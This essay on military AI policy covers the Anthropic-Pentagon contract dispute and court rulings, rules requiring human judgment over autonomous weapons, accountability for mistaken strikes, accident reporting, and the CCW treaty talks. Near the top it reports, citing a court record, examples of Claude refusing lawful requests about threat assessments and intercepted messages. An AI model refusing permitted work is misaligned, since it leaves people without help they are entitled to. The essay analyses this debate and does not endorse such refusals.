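Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that commanders couldn't depend on software that might refuse a lawful order. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column sympathetic to the Pentagon, cites examples from the court record of Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Pentagon officials didn't accuse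 Anthropic of secretly tampering with Claude.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The US reportedly still used Claude in Maven during the war.

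Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the courts reached opposite results:

- **California, 27 August.** One law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms doesn't fit that definition, and set the designation aside.
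- **Washington, 25 September.** The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. By two votes to one, the appeals court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. It upheld the exclusion.

The Washington court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its opinions. Lin had concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that honest, open restrictions aren't the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. In late September, Lin's order and the exclusion under the other law were both still in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

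### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The courts interpreted procurement laws and didn't decide whether an AI company should have a say in how an army uses its product. The Pentagon has a strong argument for controlling that use itself. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army that buys from twenty companies can't plan a battle around twenty sets of conditions. If a model refuses to translate an intercepted message about an ambush, soldiers could die.

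But that refusal has little to do with Anthropic's two limits. A model can translate violent messages and still be barred from choosing targets on its own. Anthropic had also developed a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. The Pentagon's examples make a good case for demanding a better-trained model, but a weaker one for demanding its use in autonomous weapons.

Suppliers also know things about their product that the buyer doesn't. An engine maker states the temperature above which its engines may fail, and air forces don't regard that as interference. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons is partly a warning of this kind, but it doesn't specify a failure rate low enough for the company to lift it. A contract could set that rate, for example by allowing a use only after independent testers had shown that no more than one attack in 10,000 would be wrong.

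It also matters when a supplier can enforce its limit, because the army can buy elsewhere if the supplier sets a condition before the sale. A supplier that can switch the software off later can stop an operation halfway, and a hacker who broke into the company might be able to do the same. Trump's June memorandum reasonably requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. But it also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want any limit on government use.

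Even if a supplier wins such a dispute, the public gets limited protection, because a competitor may accept the terms the supplier refused. Anthropic's limits also allowed Claude to help with targeting as long as people made the decisions, so they would not prevent a strike like the one in Minab, where people approved a false target.

### Five seconds for a person to decide

Congress could pass a law that binds both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that have to react at once. The group also wants suppliers to document a model's training data and known ways of failing before they win a contract.

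Opponents object to the delay. If 100 drones attacked a base and one operator spent five seconds on each, he would need more than eight minutes. Drones flying at 100 kilometres per hour would cover about 14 kilometres in that time. The exclusion for defensive systems covers that case. A five-second delay matters much less in an attack on a supply truck. At 60 kilometres per hour the truck moves 83 metres, and a drone overhead can follow it.

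Jamming is a more serious problem. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a decision from anyone, so the rule would either ground it or force a commander to waive the rule before launch. If commanders waived the rule whenever they expected jamming, it would rarely apply at a front like Ukraine's.

Critics add that an enemy without such a rule would gain an advantage. That is plausible in air combat or a battle between swarms, where the faster side may destroy the slower one. It is much less convincing for planned strikes on buildings, where an enemy's speed doesn't make the strike more urgent. A human check can also save an army ammunition and prevent attacks on its own troops.

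Five seconds may also be too short to do much good. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide. In five seconds, an operator can notice a school bus in clear video but can't check whether a database entry is out of date. The rule would mainly stop people from approving targets as fast as they can press a button.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law but set no minimum time. It would require ways to supervise a weapon, stop an attack and take manual control. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. It seems hard for a drone with no radio link to meet these requirements. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. Senator Mark Kelly added language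 to keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also gave the job of checking the weapons' reliability to the test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

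The draft isn't law, and the House and Senate have been negotiating a final version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If that version omits the human-judgment rules, they may return in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, whose bill supplied most of the text, as next in line to chair the committee.

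### Britain reconsiders

British defence officials were considering in mid-2026 whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

Such a change would bring Britain closer to the American position, since Directive 3000.09 has never required a person to choose every target. Britain's 2022 policy was already flexible, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean setting a weapon's limits in advance. The effect of a change would therefore depend on what replaced the requirement. The US names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. If Britain dropped its rule without adding a similar review, it would have fewer formal checks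 than the US.

The official's remark explains why an army might want faster weapons, but it isn't evidence that they would work. Russia's disregard for a British rule wouldn't affect how well a British drone can tell a tractor from a tank.

### Who answers when nobody meant to kill

**Commanders** rarely face criminal charges for an honest mistake. Prosecutors in a war-crimes case usually have to show intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and an officer who properly checked a false target label and believed it had none of these. In 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it found the attack unintentional.

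The Pentagon can still punish carelessness. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. It is harder to say what care means when a commander can't inspect a model's reasoning. He can reasonably rely on a system in the conditions in which it was tested, but he is at fault if he sends a drone trained on summer fields into snow after engineers have warned him. Trump's memorandum also promises that commanders will remain accountable, but that passage concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken killings.

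**Developers** have strong legal protection in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. This rule is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody can specify in advance how it will label every scene. The warning requirement gives suppliers a good reason to disclose known failures.

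They may not need that defence for harm caused in combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the United States and companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because the deaths arose from combat.

Developers also answer to the Pentagon. Rules that took effect in September 2026 hold software teams fully accountable for AI-written code and require a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). A careless contractor could lose work under these rules, but victims gain no right to compensation.

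**States** usually pay compensation, if anyone does. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. Payment depends on diplomacy as much as on fault, so families in a country with less influence may get nothing.

This leaves a gap in accountability, because each person may have acted reasonably on what he knew even though the process as a whole killed dozens of people. Punishing the last officer to approve the target would satisfy a demand for blame but would do little to update an old database or add a missing test. A commander could instead name one official in advance to answer for the accuracy of each targeting system, with the power to suspend it.

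### Do accidents have to be reported?

Nobody can hold that official to account without records. The Brennan Center argues that the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI from Congress and the public, and that suppliers' trade secrets may prevent the Pentagon itself from monitoring how well the systems work. Directive 3000.09 requires the test office to set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, but that requirement doesn't extend to publishing accidents. Much of what the public knows about the Navy's drone-boat accidents came from journalists and anonymous sources.

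The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose a fault causes a near miss on one mission in 100 and a mass-casualty failure on one in 10,000. Over 1,000 missions, an army would expect ten near misses and have about a 10% chance of a mass-casualty failure. If units reported the near misses, engineers could probably find the fault before it caused a disaster.

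Which cases get reported depends on what counts as a failure. Palantir says its software did nothing wrong before the Minab strike, so a repository limited to malfunctions might leave that case out. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship was a near miss, but it might also be left out because the chatbot wasn't a weapon. A useful rule would require a report whenever a false target or warning got past a reviewer, whatever the cause.

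Units also have to be willing to report. The US armed services run separate safety and disciplinary investigations after aircraft accidents. They keep what witnesses tell safety investigators confidential so that people will admit mistakes. The same arrangement would help engineers repair military AI, but victims' families would learn less about who was at fault.

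## International rules for autonomous weapons and military AI accidents

A country's own rules bind only its own forces, but every party to an armed conflict must follow international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which applies to autonomous weapons although it never mentions AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists three relevant duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments have discussed additional rules for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to write some by 2028, but they did not agree on whether those rules would be binding.

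### What the law of war already requires

**Distinction** means that armies may attack only combatants and military objects. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, also bans attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must assume that the person is one. A classifier with a high score can still fall short of this standard if most of the vehicles it flags are harmless, as in the earlier example of a drone over 10,000 vehicles.

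**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker should expect is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander can apply this rule without being able to predict individual errors, but it is hard to apply if the weapon's error rate is unknown. Suppose a drone sent against a radar has a 1% chance of hitting a bus instead and killing all 40 people aboard. The expected toll is 0.4 deaths, which the commander can weigh against the military value of destroying the radar. If nobody has tested the drone in snow, its error rate there might be 1% or 50%. The expected toll could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 20 deaths, too wide a range for the commander to make that comparison.

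The proportionality rule helps less against common-cause failures, because a fault shared by many weapons can make hundreds of mistaken attacks in one day far more likely without raising the expected toll.

**Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. This duty falls on the people who plan and decide on an attack, so it covers targets proposed by decision-support software. UN investigators faulted the United States over Minab for failing to verify the target, not for using a forbidden weapon. A commander can't cancel an attack by a drone that has no radio link, so he must take precautions before launch, such as choosing a smaller area and a shorter flight.

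The law of war does less to prevent hacking and theft. A soldier who takes over an enemy drone and flies it into a crowd of civilians commits the same crime as one who uses his own drone, but no rule expressly requires an army to secure its weapons against hackers. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to act to keep exported weapons from reaching unauthorized users. It covers tanks, missiles and their parts, but not a copied file of model weights.

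### When is an updated weapon a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon they develop or buy and determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded governments in March that these reviews are already a legal obligation. The obligation binds only the protocol's members, which don't include the United States, Israel or Türkiye, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. Members don't have to show their reviews to anyone.

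Lawyers can review a rifle once, because it will shoot in much the same way for decades. Suppose they approve a drone that attacks tanks, and a software update then lets it attack pickup trucks as well. Because farmers drive pickups as well as some armed groups, the drone is now much more likely to kill a civilian, even though its hardware hasn't changed.

Governments haven't settled whether such an update requires a fresh review. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records France and the United States both calling the review of modified systems unresolved. A workable rule might require a new review whenever an update adds a type of target or raises the measured error rate above the level the lawyers approved. This rule wouldn't settle whether software that only recommends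 targets needs any review.

### What the experts agreed in September

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write "elements" of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

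Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting what the report contains:

- a definition of lethal autonomous weapons
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions
- a requirement for control and human judgement
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects
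- measures on responsibility and accountability

The definition of an autonomous weapon limits what the other rules cover. The GGE on LAWS's official December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The chair later recorded that the final definition also depends on a system's capabilities. Software that recommends a school as a target to a human planner therefore falls outside the definition.

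In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, particularly valued the July draft's ban on using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The draft also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions. It set no maximum error rate, so each government would still decide how predictable a weapon must be.

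The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus is a lawful target only while it is used for a military purpose, such as carrying troops. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon, and a drone launched in between could not detect the change.

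The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from 3 September, shows how negotiators weakened the text in the last week. The chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations had objected to the word "shall" in it because treaties use that word, and the chair feared that "should" would water down existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revised draft didn't mention the transfer of these weapons or their possible diversion to unintended recipients, an omission that matters for theft. The CCW's members did endorse eleven guiding principles in 2019 that call for states to consider hacking, false data and acquisition by terrorists when they develop such weapons, but the principles aren't binding.

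Even the agreed text has an uncertain status. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. Türkiye added that they don't require constant human control or the sharing of source code or training data.

### Two more years

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Before the Geneva review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

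The conference began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, and adds that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the group's new mandate, so the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

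The compromise gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement "is still open". The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity.

The result came more from the CCW's consensus rule than from the balance of opinion. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. That number overstates support for a treaty, since "instrument" can also mean a non-binding text. By August, Stop Killer Robots had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

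### The case for a treaty and the case against

Austria argued in September that without common rules, countries will interpret the law differently and undermine it. One army may accept a 1% error rate over a town, while another may never measure its error rate. A treaty could replace some of these judgements with rules that a commander can check before launch, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people.

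Supporters also want to act before armies come to depend on the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to negotiate a protocol within a year for that reason. One precedent is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which countries agreed in 1995 before any army had used them widely. But most armies had little need for the lasers, whereas drones that work under jamming are valuable to both sides in Ukraine.

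Russia holds that existing law is enough. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The American delegate stressed that much remains unclear, including how existing rules apply to these weapons, and asked for several years and specialist subgroups to work it out. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that countries face different threats.

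These arguments are somewhat persuasive against a complete ban, since a rule drafted too early might forbid a drone that checks its target while permitting an artillery shell that can't. They are less persuasive against a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, because nobody can know that such a weapon reduces harm. The claim that existing law is sufficient is also hard to defend if governments need years to agree on what that law requires.

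Opponents are more convincing when they argue that a protocol binds only the countries that accept it. If Russia stays out, its neighbours may regret having joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. Campaigners had won that treaty through negotiations outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. States could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way, and it could still matter without those powers, since more than 160 countries joined the mine ban. But South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

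A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover some of the deadliest known failures, such as the attack on the school at Minab and the 1988 attack on an Iranian airliner, because people approved both attacks.

### Agreements that don't bind

Non-binding agreements can cover more kinds of AI because governments give up less by joining them. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the widest scope. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

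The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Countries that endorse it promise to test safety and security throughout each system's life cycle, train staff to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. If a system keeps learning, they should check that it hasn't lost important safety features. These promises address recent failures more directly than anything in the Geneva text. But nobody checks whether countries keep them, and the United States wrote the declaration three years before the strike at Minab. The declaration also doesn't require countries to tell each other about accidents.

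Since 2023 governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The blueprint from the 2024 Seoul summit, which about 60 countries endorsed, calls for security measures to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. It is one of the few international texts to deal with something like theft. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on human responsibility, testing and training, Reuters reported. Neither the United States nor China signed.

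The channel for AI incidents that the US and China announced in September 2026 has a narrower purpose, which is to let the two governments talk when something goes wrong. It could be useful if one country's AI agent broke into the other's network, or if a stolen model were used in an attack, depending on what the two governments count as an incident and whether each answers when the other calls. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

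| | Decision support | Hacking | Theft | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Covered, through the duty to verify targets | Applies to attacks by hackers | No specific rule | Precautions before an attack |
| Geneva talks | Not covered | 2019 principles advise safeguards | 2019 principles mention terrorists | Testing and risk reduction |
| Political Declaration | Covered | Security testing | No specific promise | Ability to switch systems off |
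| REAIM | Covered | General warnings about misuse | Seoul blueprint | Testing and training |
| US-China channel | Unclear | Possible | Possible | Its main purpose |

### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missile silos from space because silos take months to build and are hard to hide. Autonomy is harder to verify because it is a property of software. Two drones may look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval, and the difference could be a single setting.

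If 5% of a country's 1,000 drones carry forbidden software, inspectors who examine 20 randomly chosen drones have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. But the country could load permitted software before the visit and restore the forbidden version that evening. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers in little more than an hour, so changing the software on a thousand drones overnight is plausible.

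Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A program can condense a drone's software into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one character. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved version and check it later without rereading the software. A match would prove only that the software is the same, so somebody would first have to establish that the approved version waits for human approval. The inspectors would also have to compute the hash themselves, because a country could program a drone to display the right hash while running different software. Every security patch changes the hash, so a country that updated 20 types of drone once a month would need 240 new examinations a year.

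Few armies would let foreigners examine their software, since anyone who finds a flaw can use it to hack the weapon. Türkiye's insistence on keeping its source code and training data private is probably not unusual. Examining wreckage isn't a good substitute, as the dispute over the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia showed.

Sealed records might work better. Each weapon's control station could log who approved which target and when, with a digital signature that exposes later changes, and the army would open the log only if an attack went wrong. This wouldn't reveal the targeting software. But a drone without a radio link would destroy its own record when it exploded, and a government that ordered an illegal attack could refuse to hand over the log.

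Treaties can do some good without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, and countries have largely respected it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program after joining. Autonomous weapons are closer to the biological weapons case if armies think they will win battles with them.

It's easier to verify what a weapon does than how it decides. A rule that armed uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from another country's warships could be checked with radar alone, whether software or a sailor is steering.

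### Telling the other side about an accident

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed, killing nobody. India acknowledged the accident two days later. The two nuclear-armed countries had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover a cruise missile launched by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it had to decide what to do without an explanation from India.

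An agreement on military AI accidents could require states to send a message within minutes when a weapon leaves its permitted area or stops obeying orders. In a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the 1972 agreement, the US and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea and agreed to discuss incidents regularly. It worked reasonably well without settling any of the larger disputes between the two countries.

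An attacker could call a deliberate strike an accident. A warning is more believable if the sender gives something up by sending it. A government that reports a runaway drone could also send the drone's position and course, so that the other country can shoot it down. If ten drones are heading for a base and the message covers only one, the defenders can conclude that the strike is deliberate.

Notification is hardest for theft, because a country that admits losing a drone's model weights tells every enemy that somebody can now design patterns to fool that drone. The country could replace the model before issuing a warning, but others would be exposed in the meantime. Allies who use the same drone have the best claim to an early warning, and a private agreement among them would be much easier to reach than one with an enemy.

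In September, the United States made the more modest suggestion that countries hold voluntary exchanges about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence. India made a similar proposal. Such talks cost little, and a small country could learn from them how to run a weapons review. But each government would choose what to present, so the others would probably hear about its procedures and not its accidents. The exchanges would be more useful if each participant also had to describe one failure a year, including how its staff discovered it.
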